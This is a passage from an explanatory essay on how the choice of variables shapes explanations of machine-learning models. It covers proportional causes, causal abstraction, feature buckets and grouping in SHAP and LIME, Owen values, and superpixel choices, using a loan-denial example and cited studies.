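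This explanation satisfies several of the criteria perfectly, as does the all-inclusive variable that Franklin-Hall constructed for Sophie. But Ana learns nothing from it that she didn't know when she opened the letter. The same problem arises with any yes-or-no classifier. Buijsman criticises a proposal to explain a bird classifier by the rule that it responds to a certain set of images, those of robins. He compares this to a child asking why a bird is a robin and getting a long list of robin sightings, when "because it has a red breast" would do.

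Requiring a cause to be distinct from its effect doesn't exclude the denial region, just as it didn't exclude Franklin-Hall's variable. Chalupka and colleagues assume that the behaviour they want to explain is "in no way represented in the image", so that it can't count as causing itself. In Ana's case, this assumption rules out "she applied in a way that the model denies" as a cause, but not "her ratio was above 0.40 or she had three missed payments".

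What helps is to require that the causes be distinct from one another. We can do this in three steps:

1. Describe the application by variables that someone could change separately, such as the debt ratio and the number of missed payments.
2. Hold all of them but one at their actual values.
3. Group the values of the remaining variable by the model's output.

For Ana, the ratios fall into two groups, above 0.40 and not above it. All numbers of missed payments fall into one group, so they explain nothing. For Carla, whom the model denied only for her missed payments, the numbers of missed payments fall into two groups and the ratios into one. For Dev, whom it denied on both grounds, varying either variable alone gives a single group, so we have to vary the two together.

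This procedure relies on Blanchard's distinction between alternatives and separate causes. Wei Fang and Jiji Zhang, in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, call that distinction "bogus". They point out that we can redefine "a red target or tickling" as "a red target, or tickling without a red target", whose two parts, like scarlet and crimson, can't occur together. Likewise, we could describe the denial region as "a ratio above 0.40, or three missed payments with a ratio of 0.40 or less".

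But even if we reword the either-or, we can still change Ana's missed payments without changing her ratio, and the procedure depends only on that. Fang and Zhang's own view is that proportionality depends on the range of possibilities we consider. This view also gives the right result for Ana if we consider only changes to her ratio.

The denial region can be a useful explanation. If the model used only the debt ratio, "above 0.40" would describe the whole region. Telling Ana this would help her because she can understand a debt ratio, and work out how to change it, without already knowing what the model does. But for a large network, often the only known description of the region is "whatever the network denies".

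Requiring separate variables rules out some choices but still leaves more than one. Income and debt payments meet the requirement as well as the ratio and missed payments do. Chalupka and colleagues note that x and 2x can't be two distinct causal variables, and the same goes for monthly and annual income. They also allow that two features of an image, such as its average brightness and the shapes in it, may involve the same pixels. To intervene on the brightness, we must then change the pixels in a way that preserves the shapes, which is sometimes impossible.

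### Score or decision

Many models calculate a number first and turn it into a decision afterwards. Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant a risk score of 100 times the debt ratio, plus 50 for three or more missed payments, and denies everyone who scores above 40. Its decisions are exactly the same as before. For applicants with one missed payment, the results are:

| Ratio | Score | Decision |
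|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 35 | approval |
| 0.40 | 40 | approval |
| 0.45 | 45 | denial |
| 0.50 | 50 | denial |
| 0.67 | 67 | denial |

If we want to explain the decision, the last three ratios belong together and "above 0.40" is the right description. That description is too coarse to explain the score, because raising someone's ratio above 0.40 could lead to a score of 45 or 67, so each ratio needs its own group.

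The choice of output also affects feature attributions. Ana's ratio would get the same Shapley value at 0.45 as at 0.67 if the output is the decision, but 22 points more at 0.67 if the output is the score. The 22-point difference assumes the version of the method that sets the known features and leaves the others undisturbed. Readers can't tell from the attributions alone which output they explain.

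Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, consider the reverse problem of how finely to describe the effect of a given cause. They suggest using the finest description on which every value of the cause still has one definite effect. If the cause is "ratio above 0.40 or not" and Ana's missed payments stay at one, the finest such description of the score is "above 40 or not", which is the decision. So the coarse cause matches the decision, and the exact ratio matches the score.

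When effects involve chance, the rule may not give a single answer. Suppose one value of the cause leads to four results with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, or with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, depending on how someone sets that value. Merging the first result with the second and the third with the fourth gives each group a probability of 0.5 in both cases. So does merging the first with the third and the second with the fourth, and neither grouping is finer than the other. This can't happen with a model that always gives the same output for the same input, but it can with one that picks its output at random, as chatbots usually do.

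*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends causal feature learning to group causes and effects at the same time, which is useful when nobody has settled on an outcome to explain. Ana wants to know why the bank turned her down, so the outcome to explain is the decision. A bank employee who wants to know why average scores have risen since last year has to explain the score.

### Coarse descriptions of a network's insides

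People with access to a network can also change its internal quantities to test a coarse description of its calculation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) starts from the observation that, in one sense, we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because its weights and equations fix everything it does. But we lack higher-level variables that would make its behaviour intelligible.

The theory of causal abstraction provides a test for such variables. Let L be the network, H the coarse description, and i an intervention on the network. The description passes if

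$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention we consider. Here τ translates the network's internal numbers into the values of H's variables, and ω(i) is the intervention on H that corresponds to i. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and apply it to the description.

In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, the description is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. The network has a pair of hidden units for each check, and the two units in a pair hold the same number exactly when the corresponding inputs are equal.

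Suppose we run the network on 0, 0, 0, 1. The first pair of inputs is equal and the second isn't, so the output is 0. On 0, 1, 1, 1, the second pair is equal and the first isn't, so the output is also 0. Now we repeat the first run, but copy in the values of the first pair of hidden units from the second run. According to the circuit, both checks now fail, so they agree and the output should be 1, which is what the network produces. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. We could use the same method to test whether a neural network that decides on loans calculates a debt ratio internally by copying the values of the relevant units from an application with a ratio of 0.35 into a run on Ana's.

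For larger networks, researchers try a sample of swaps and report how often the network and the description agree. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that this rate depends on which inputs and swaps they sample. A description may match the network well when they swap a tenth of its variables at a time and badly when they swap half. The samples are also often too small for the precision people claim. By Asiaee's simplest formula, estimating the rate to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 swaps.

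Passing the test also doesn't show that a description is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. The paper reports that many methods for explaining networks likewise find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It adds that a trained network often contains several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, like the two grounds for Dev's denial, so incompatible descriptions can fit equally well. One remedy it recommends is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and see whether it does just as well.

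The most serious criticism concerns the translation τ. Researchers have mostly used simple, linear translations, although the theory doesn't require them to. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any translation is allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In experiments with flexible translations, they got 100 percent agreement between an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence and language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

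Roughly, if a layer of the network gives every input its own pattern of activity, a powerful enough translation can recover the input from the pattern and then compute the algorithm itself. The denial region succeeds for a similar reason, since we can always construct a variable that fits if we may use any variable we like.

Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but the test then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues found that as the language models learned, simpler translations became enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the translation seems to matter. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

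## Tables of data: buckets, encodings and grouped features

Many models used to decide on loans, insurance or benefits take as input a table with one row per person and one column per feature. People often choose the columns for reasons unrelated to explanation. An analyst may round ages to decades because the survey did, or split occupation into a dozen yes-or-no columns because the software accepts only numbers. A feature attribution method then scores each column, and readers take the scores to be about people's ages and occupations.

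Coarsening a feature, for example by replacing exact ages with age brackets, may erase a difference that the model responds to. Merging features, for example by replacing income and debt payments with their ratio, changes which variables get a score.

### Age in buckets

Suppose a lender's model considers only age and denies everyone under 35. Applicants are between 20 and 69, and all 50 ages are equally common. The model denies people at 15 of the 50 ages, so if we count a denial as 1 and an approval as 0, the baseline is 0.30. The model denies a woman of 30. Learning her exact age moves the expected output from 0.30 to 1, so her age has a Shapley value of 0.70.

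Hwang and colleagues imagine a similar applicant, whose lender sorts ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" before explaining her rejection. In our example, the model denies half of the people under 50, so learning only that the applicant is under 50 raises the expected output from 0.30 to 0.50. Her age therefore scores 0.20, and a positive score counts towards denial. The table adds two other ways of dividing ages and a second applicant, a 45-year-old whom the model approves.

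| How the explanation divides ages | Score of age at 30 (denied) | Score of age at 45 (approved) |
|---|---|---|
| exact age | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| below 50; 50 and above | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| five decades, starting with 20–29 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| below 35; 35 and above | 0.70 | −0.30 |

The second row even gets the direction of age's effect wrong for the older applicant. The model approved her only because of her age, yet the explanation implies that her age counted against her.

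Proportionality explains these differences. "Below 35" divides ages where the decision changes, so once we know whether an applicant is below 35, her exact age adds no information about the decision. "Below 50" groups 15 ages that the model denies with 15 that it approves. Exact age and "below 35" each carry 0.88 bits of information about the decision, while "below 50" carries 0.28.

The decades carry 0.68 bits, but they do no better than "below 50" for the applicant of 30, because her decade, 30 to 39, contains the cutoff. A measure that averages over all applicants can therefore give a higher score to a grouping that fails the person who asked for the explanation. Adding buckets does not fix this either, because two buckets with the boundary in the right place are better than five with misplaced boundaries.

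In most models the cutoff for age would depend on other features, so the right boundary may differ between applicants. We can find the boundaries for a given applicant by holding their other features fixed and grouping ages the way we grouped Ana's possible ratios. A model made of hundreds of decision trees may change its output slightly at dozens of ages, in which case any short list of buckets misses some of those changes.

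Another defect of the 0.20 score is that adding it to the baseline gives 0.50, the average output for people under 50, instead of this applicant's output. Software can avoid this by treating everyone in a bucket as having the same age, but the score then depends on which age it uses. If it treats everyone under 50 as 34, the model denies them all, the baseline rises to 0.60, and age scores 0.40. If it treats them as 35, the model approves everybody, and age scores 0 even though the model denied this applicant because of her age.

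### Tests on census data

Hwang and colleagues ran tests on 2018 American Community Survey records from Virginia. The first dataset has eight features for each of 46,144 people, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The second has 16 features for each of 25,524 people, used to predict whether someone has public health insurance. They trained an XGBoost model on each dataset. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

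Their most striking example is one person in the income data. With exact ages, age was the most important feature, with a score of 0.99 in absolute value. They then sorted ages into 12 buckets of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its bucket. In the same model's explanation for the same person, age now scored 0.37 and dropped from first to fifth place.

In other tests, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. The income data has only eight features, but the ranking has far more places because the researchers split each categorical feature into one column per category. They also retrained the model for these tests, so that it too received buckets. Such a model can't respond to differences within a bucket, and it may really depend less on age than the original did. The 20-place shifts therefore show that preparing the data differently can produce a different model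 with a different explanation, not that the explanation of any one model is unreliable.

The same caution applies to some of the tests on race. When the researchers retrained the model with one racial category kept separate and the others merged, the average importance of race fell whichever category they kept. However, when only "Asian" remained separate, the very few people for whom race was the most important feature had a higher average score for race than with the original categories.

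Further tests kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to the explanation method, although one sentence in the paper's formal account suggests that the model was trained on the altered data. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance assigned to race close to zero, yet about 98 percent of the explanations still added up to the model's original decision. The choice of buckets or categories can therefore hide a model's reliance on a protected feature such as age or race.

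Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is by itself a strong signal for the model, and that merging the categories dilutes it. If so, the merged category fails proportionality, like "below 50", because it groups people whom the model treats differently. "White or Black" then has no definite effect on the output, because the effect depends on which of the two we enter.

Entering a different value in the race column is a clear operation, but it is much less clear what it would mean to change a person's race. Dong points out that people disagree about whether race is biological, social or partly both, and that each view implies a different intervention.

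### How much the scores move

The person whose age fell to fifth place is a single case and may not be typical. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) checked what usually happens, using a random forest, another model built from decision trees, trained on older American census data. Patel kept the model fixed, sorted ages into three, five or ten buckets, replaced each age with the midpoint of its bucket, and compared explanations for 120 people.

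Across the six ways of forming buckets, the typical change in age's score was 2.4 to 59 times SHAP's own run-to-run variation. Yet the order of the features hardly changed, and for a typical person the top three stayed the same. The typical change was only about two percentage points of predicted probability with three equal-width buckets, which had the largest effect, and about a tenth of a point with ten buckets.

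A reader who wants only the few most important features would rarely notice the difference, but someone who compares the sizes of two scores might. Patel left open whether changes of this size would alter anyone's decision. The test covered only one feature, one model and one dataset, so it doesn't contradict the larger shifts that Hwang and colleagues found for some people.

Patel also proved that, for SHAP, putting buckets in front of a fixed model is equivalent to leaving the model alone and replacing each person's age, including the ages in the comparison group, with the value that stands for their bucket. In both sets of results, then, the explanation concerns a slightly different applicant. In the lender example, treating the woman of 30 as 35 gave age a score of 0 because it described an applicant the model would have approved. In Patel's test, this replacement changed the predicted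 class for between 0.8 and 5.8 percent of people.

LIME, another popular method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for random variations on the person's data. Its scores for age changed by more than its own run-to-run variation for only two of the six ways of forming buckets. LIME varies much more from run to run and may be too noisy to show the effect, so this result doesn't clearly count in its favour. By default, it also sorts every continuous feature into four buckets, so people who use the standard settings get explanations in terms of buckets even if they never chose any. Patel had to switch this off.

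### A ratio in place of two columns

Suppose we explain Ana's denial by comparing her with a reference applicant who earns 4,000, pays 800 a month on debts and has one missed payment. The model approves the reference applicant, whose ratio is 0.20. Replacing only the income with Ana's raises the ratio to 0.33, and replacing only the debt payments raises it to 0.30. The model would approve the application in both cases, and denies it only when both figures are Ana's. Whichever figure we replace second changes the decision, so each has a Shapley value of one half. If the explanation uses the ratio instead, the ratio gets the full score of 1.

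The even split depends on the reference applicant. All three in the table have a ratio of 0.20 and one missed payment.

| Reference income | Reference debt payments | Score of Ana's income | Score of Ana's debt payments | Score of Ana's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 800 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Compared with someone who earns 5,000 and pays 1,000, Ana's income is enough for a denial by itself, and her debt payments aren't. Compared with someone who earns 2,500 and pays 500, her debt payments are enough and her income isn't. The ratio scores 1 every time. It was already a more stable cause of the denial than income, and its scores are more stable too. SHAP usually averages over many reference applicants, so its scores for income and debt payments mix cases like these three.

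Lenders might also give a model all three columns. Suppose the model uses only the ratio column, and applicants earn 2,400 or 4,000 and pay 800 or 1,200, with all four combinations equally common. Only Ana's combination has a ratio above 0.40, so the baseline is 0.25 and the three scores must add up to 0.75. How the 0.75 is divided among the columns depends on what it means for a column to be absent.

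| Method | Income | Debt payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| set the known columns, draw the rest from the comparison group | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| average over applicants who share the known values | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| the same average, but always reveal income and debt payments before the ratio | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the first two methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and note that they agree only when the features are statistically independent. A column computed from two others can't be independent of them. The third method follows *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) in allowing only orders that respect a known direction of influence, such as from gene activity to disease.

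The first row correctly shows which column the model reads, but computing it means giving the model impossible applicants, such as one with an income of 4,000, payments of 800 and a ratio of 0.50. The last row is closer to what Ana can change, since she can alter her ratio only through her income or payments. Income, payments and the ratio aren't separate causes, so it is clearer to score either the ratio or the two figures it comes from.

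### Several columns for one feature

A model usually receives occupation as a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each job. Suppose an explanation gives missed payments a score of −0.30, where a negative score counts against approval, and gives four occupation columns −0.20, −0.15, −0.10 and −0.05. Missed payments rank first, but the occupation columns add up to −0.50, so occupation ranks first if we treat them as one feature.

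There is good reason to treat the occupation columns as one variable, since an applicant who isn't a nurse must have some other occupation or none. Changing one column alone may describe a person with two main occupations. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". If the model predicts a low risk of lung cancer, both columns could get credit for the same fact, that the patient doesn't smoke. To measure the effect of a whole feature, they add up the scores of its columns.

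Patel gives the explanation method a single occupation column, which the model splits up internally, so occupation gets one score instead of 15.

Other ways of combining scores can reverse the ranking again. *GRASP* (2026), a method for choosing which features a medical model should use, scores a group by the average importance of its members. The average for the four occupation columns is 0.125, which would put occupation back below missed payments. An average may suit choosing features, since a group doesn't score higher merely for having more members. But it is a poor measure of how much someone's occupation affected one decision, because it would fall if the software split the same occupations into more columns.

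### Adding up scores or scoring the group

Even where a group makes sense, the sum of its members' scores may differ from the score it gets as a single player. Suppose that a model denies an applicant who has been in her job for less than a year, has lived at her address for less than a year, and has no savings, but would approve her if any one of these were different. The reference applicant differs on all three. Each feature then scores one third, so the job and the address add up to two thirds, but grouped as a single player they score one half.

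If we treat the job and the address as one feature, "time in place", there are two players, and the denial needs both, so each scores one half. Grouping has moved a sixth of the credit to savings, although the applicant and the model are unchanged. In general, if a denial needs all of *n* features and we group *k* of them, their separate scores sum to *k*/*n*, but the group scores 1/(*n* − *k* + 1). If we group nine of ten features, the sum is 0.9, but the group scores one half.

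Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend scoring the group as one player, which is faster. The number of terms in the Shapley formula doubles with each extra player, so putting 50 features into five groups cuts that number by a factor of more than ten trillion. They also proved that the group's score equals the sum of its features' separate Shapley values if the model's output is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, and features in different groups are statistically independent.

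The three-feature example breaks the first condition because time in place and savings affect the decision only in combination. Jullum and colleagues tested the second condition by simulating ten features with varying degrees of correlation. Even for a linear model, the two methods' scores diverged as the correlation increased. The researchers also report a large gap for a non-linear model with independent features. This is surprising because each interaction in the model involved only two features, from different groups, and the Shapley formula splits such an interaction equally with or without grouping. They estimated the scores from random samples, which may explain the gap.

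They see no reason to prefer the sum, since only the group's score satisfies the definition of a Shapley value for that set of players. The sum isn't wrong, but it assumes that the job and the address can be absent separately, while the group's score assumes that they come and go together. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, warn that scores under different groupings aren't directly comparable, because each grouping defines a different game. The change from two thirds to one half therefore doesn't show that time in place had become less important.

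The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divides the credit first between groups and then within them. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains that the Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's Shapley value. The results for the applicant with three features are as follows.

| Method | Job | Address | Job and address together | Savings |
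|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate Shapley values, added up | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| group as one player | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A drawback of the Owen value is that it gives savings twice the score of the job only because someone put the job in a group, even though all three features play the same part in the denial. Naudot and colleagues recommend the Owen value where several features are evidence of the same thing. In their fraud detection example, an unusual location, a foreign internet address and software that disguises a user's location all suggest that someone else has taken over an account.

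An applicant cannot work out from any of these scores what to change. Ana's income and debt payments each score one half against the reference applicant who earns 4,000 and pays 800. Dev has a high ratio and three missed payments, and each of these also scores one half if the reference applicant has neither problem. Ana could reverse the decision by bringing either figure to the reference applicant's level, whereas Dev would have to fix both problems.

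A simpler measure does separate them. It restores one feature to its reference value, leaves the others as they are, and records how much the output changes. Naudot and colleagues call this the counterfactual value, and it is the only measure they compare that always agrees with the effect of removing a feature. Ana's income and debt payments score 1 each, and Dev's ratio and missed payments score 0 each but 1 as a group. So the grouped explanation suits Dev, but for Ana it would hide that changing either feature is enough.

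### Groups whose effect depends on which part changed

Unlike Ana's ratio, total cholesterol has no single effect, because it combines harmful LDL with protective HDL. Dong imagines a trial in which diets keep one group of patients at high total cholesterol and another at medium, and the second group is 20 percent less likely to develop heart disease. Even if the trial was free of bias and chance error, we can't say that lowering total cholesterol reduces the risk, because the benefit may have come only from the fall in LDL.

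We can see the same problem in a model. Suppose a risk score rises by one point for every extra 10 units of LDL and falls by one point for every 10 of HDL. The reference patient has 120 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, a total of 170 if we ignore the smaller components.

| Patient | LDL | HDL | Total | Score of LDL | Score of HDL | Score of the two as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 160 | 50 | 210 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
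| Finn | 140 | 70 | 210 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Gül | 140 | 30 | 170 | +2 | +2 | +4 |

Eva and Finn both have a total of 210, but only Eva's risk is above the reference patient's, so "because her total was 210" doesn't explain Eva's risk. Gül has the same total as the reference patient, but her risk is four points higher.

Treating LDL and HDL as a single player keeps both values, unlike adding them up. The two values change together, so the player's score correctly gives their combined effect. But Finn's score is 0 because two effects cancel out, so it doesn't show that his LDL is too high, which his doctor would want to know.

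Changing the total while holding HDL constant amounts to changing LDL, as Dong observes, so it doesn't solve the problem with using the total. The usual remedy is to replace the total with its two parts. Dong doesn't insist on this in every case, because a coarse variable may be easier to measure and apply more widely, which may make a little ambiguity acceptable. Restricting the claim can also help. Ecosystems with more diverse species tend to be steadier, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in how their species interact, and so in how steady they are. Diversity may still work as a cause if we compare only habitats whose species interact in similar ways. Total cholesterol would likewise be a safer guide among patients with similar HDL.

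Broad groups in tables of data often have this problem. Jullum and colleagues trained a model on 10,302 car-insurance records to predict who would make a claim, and sorted its 23 features into personal information, track record and car information. For a single mother of four, personal information raised the prediction more than the other groups did. The researchers find this unsurprising, since she travels 27 miles to work and two of her children drive. But the group also includes her income, gender, education and home value, and we can't tell from the group's score which of these features made the difference. The effect of changing her personal information would depend on which part changed.

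They acknowledge that grouping may disguise individual contributions and that there is no "gold standard" for forming groups. They suggest grouping features by meaning or by how strongly they correlate, and trying several groupings. Naudot and colleagues add that a group should correspond to something real, and that being able to encode several quantities as one player isn't enough.

Features that are related in meaning or correlated don't necessarily have a definite effect as a group. LDL and HDL are related in meaning, while income and debt payments might be only weakly correlated, yet the debt-to-income ratio is the better merged variable. Anyone with access to the model can test a proposed merger by entering different combinations with the same merged value and comparing the outputs.

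### Reasons in a denial letter

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give applicants the right to specific reasons for a credit denial, so the right doesn't depend on guidance about particular technologies, which regulators sometimes withdraw. Applicants may have to ask for the reasons, but many lenders include them in the denial letter. Lenders commonly choose the reasons from a list of standard phrases, or reason codes, each of which may cover several columns of a model's data. The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

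When a letter has room for only four reasons, grouping can determine which ones the applicant sees. If the lender ranked the columns in the occupation example separately, the letter would cite missed payments once and occupation three times. Merging the occupation columns first would combine those three reasons into one and leave room for two others.

The sample notice in the regulation lists both insufficient income and excessive obligations in relation to income. For Ana, the second is the better reason because it corresponds to the ratio the model uses. The model denied Carla for her missed payments, so a code such as "credit history" would be a poor reason if it also covered how long she had held credit. As with a total cholesterol reading, she wouldn't know which part to change.

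## Images and text: pixels or superpixels, tokens or sentences

A table of applicants has columns that can serve as variables in an explanation, though they may be the wrong ones. A photograph has only pixel values, often more than a hundred thousand of them, and changing one rarely changes a classifier's output. To explain the output, we must first decide which pixels to group together. Text raises the same question, since we can divide it into words, sentences or passages.

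### How LIME explains an image

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the method that sorts continuous features into four buckets by default. For an image, it works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the image, hiding a random selection of patches in each.
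3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output for the class in question, such as "dog".
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

A patch's score is the number the formula multiplies it by. The standard software makes 1,000 copies and usually highlights the five patches with the highest scores. It fills each hidden patch with that patch's average colour unless the user picks another fill, and this choice can also affect the result.

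The division into patches determines which interventions the method tries and how many scores it has to estimate. It also limits the possible answers, because LIME gives each patch a single score. No division would capture why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", an example Ribeiro and colleagues mention, because the cause is the tint of the whole picture and hiding patches doesn't reveal it.

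### One dog, cut up in different ways

Suppose a model answers "dog" whenever at least 500 of a dog's 1,000 pixels are visible. Hiding any single pixel doesn't change the answer, but hiding a patch of 600 dog pixels does, because only 400 remain visible.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what LIME's scores converge to as the number of copies grows. If all copies count equally, the limit for a patch is the model's average output over copies that show it, minus the average over copies that hide it. The scores below count "dog" as 1 and any other answer as 0.

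| How we cut the dog | Patches that change the answer if hidden alone | LIME score | Share of the variation in answers that the linear formula captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| one patch of 1,000 pixels | that patch | 1 | 1 |
| 600 and 400 | the patch of 600 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 400, 300 and 300 | none | 1/2 each | 0.75 |
| ten patches of 100 | none | about 0.25 each | 0.64 |

In the third row, hiding any one patch leaves at least 600 pixels, but hiding any two leaves at most 400. If we looked only at the effect of hiding each patch by itself, we would conclude that no part of the dog mattered. LIME avoids this mistake because it also hides patches together. But its scores add up to 1.5 in the third row and about 2.5 in the last, so we can't directly compare scores from different cuts.

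Now suppose the patch with 600 dog pixels also covers 2,000 pixels of background. It still scores 1, because hiding it still changes the answer. By Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance, the background is superfluous, because once we know whether the dog pixels are visible, it makes no difference to the answer whether the background is. But the score would not show someone who saw the whole patch highlighted that more than three-quarters of it is irrelevant.

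Even the tighter patch isn't quite proportional, because hiding any 501 dog pixels would have been enough. "Patch visible or patch hidden" leaves out what happens when the patch is partly hidden, as "scarlet or cyan" leaves out the other colours. The proportional variable is whether at least 500 dog pixels are visible. It depends on a count, so no choice of patches captures it, just as none captures the sepia tint.

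The scores do reflect stability. In the third row, each of the other two patches can be visible or hidden, which gives four possible states. A patch decides the answer only when exactly one of the others is visible. That happens in two of the four states, so its score is 1/2. The same kind of count showed that a difference in Ana's income mattered at three of five levels of debt. In the second row, the patch of 600 decides the answer whether or not the rest of the dog is visible, so its effect is completely stable across these backgrounds.

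All of these backgrounds are versions of one photograph, though. The same region of another photograph may show sky, so "this patch mattered" can't be stable across images in the way that "her ratio was above 0.40" is stable across applicants. To make a claim that could hold for other images, we have to identify what the patch shows, such as a dog's head, and test that on those images. Causal feature learning avoids this problem by grouping whole images, but its groups may have no description that people can use.

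### When a boundary cuts through the cause

Garreau and Mardaoui solved the method exactly for some very simple models. One of them outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise, and LIME hides patches by painting them black. If the whole shape lies inside one patch, that patch scores 1 and the others score 0. If the shape extends over *p* patches, then with equal weighting each of them scores

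$$\frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}}$$

because a patch makes a difference only when the other *p* − 1 are all visible, and each is visible half the time. A shape spread over four patches gives each a score of 1/8.

If any part of the shape, however small, crosses into a neighbouring patch, the main patch's score drops from 1 to 1/2 and the neighbour also gets 1/2. So moving a patch boundary by a few pixels can halve a score, even though the image and the model are the same.

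For a linear model, by contrast, the patch boundaries are harmless. A patch's score is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's weight times the difference between its value and the fill. If the fill is one fixed colour, the score of two merged patches is the sum of their separate scores, much as scores for groups of columns add up when the groups don't interact.

In real networks, pixels interact a great deal. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's top five patches with the top five found by summing pixel scores from another method, integrated gradients. The overlap, measured as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer classifying tiny images and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large network classifying ordinary photographs. For the large network, then, scoring patches directly often picks out different parts of the picture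 than summing pixel scores does.

Smaller patches also require more copies. In Garreau and Mardaoui's worst-case guarantee, the number of copies needed grows with the seventh power of the number of patches, so doubling the patches requires 128 times as many copies. Scoring the dog's 1,000 pixels separately would take more than LIME's default of 1,000 copies just to have as many equations as unknowns.

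### Grids, superpixels and boxes of text

To test how much it matters for real classifiers how an image is cut into patches, Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared more than 300 combinations of patches, sampling methods and scoring formulas, using 1,000 photographs and three image classifiers. They hid each photograph's pixels step by step, once starting with the pixels an explanation ranked lowest and once with those it ranked highest. With a good ranking, the classifier's output should stay high for a long time in the first case and drop quickly in the second, so they scored each combination by the difference between the two cases.

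When Pihlgren and Främling replaced a 7 × 7 grid with about as many superpixels from SLIC, a common algorithm, the score rose by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points with each of the four formulas they used. Switching between those formulas, which include LIME's and SHAP's, changed it by at most 1.2 points. The number of altered copies mattered much more than the choice of patches or formula. With random sampling, LIME scored 6.8 with 50 copies and 25.8 with several thousand. The comparison of patches is fair on this test, but Pihlgren and Främling say nobody knows whether a higher score makes an explanation more useful to people.

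Superpixels suit photographs better than scanned invoices because an object in a photograph often has a fairly uniform colour. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 types and applied LIME to invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confused. They tried nine ways of cutting up the page, some of which used text-recognition software to draw a box around each piece of text. Five of the nine follow.

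| Patches | Agreement between runs | Fit of the linear formula | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quickshift superpixels (LIME's default) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| boxes of text | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| boxes of text, plus the rest of the page as one patch | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

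Insertion starts from a blank page, reveals the highest-ranked patches first and measures the network's confidence along the way. Deletion starts from the full page and hides those patches first. The boxes do best on both tests, but they lose that lead once the rest of the page is also treated as a patch. Part of their advantage may therefore come from leaving that area out of the comparison.

The column for agreement between runs measures explanation robustness. The crude 4 × 4 grid has the highest agreement because chance has less influence when there are fewer scores to estimate. If we used this measure alone, we would treat the whole page as a single patch, which would get the same rank every time and explain as little as "her application was in the group the model denies".

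Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that reveals their type, and earlier researchers had found that networks rely on this shortcut for 25 to 50 percent of their predictions. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents. When the patches were boxes of text, LIME ranked the code as the most important patch for 15 of them. When the patches were SLIC superpixels, LIME put the code in the top five for only five of those 15 documents, and the code's average rank in the other ten was about 39.

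Telnoff and colleagues suggest that the superpixels merged the small code with the background and so diluted its importance. Merging alone can't explain this, since the dog's patch kept its score of 1 with 2,000 background pixels attached. A boundary that cuts the code in two would also lower its score, as Garreau and Mardaoui showed, and having more patches makes every rank noisier. Whatever the cause, the box has better boundaries, because someone who sees it highlighted knows that the code mattered but can't tell what mattered from a highlighted patch of margin. The claim that the code mattered can also be stable across documents. In another group's experiments, obscuring the codes made even advanced models much less accurate.

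### Regions within regions

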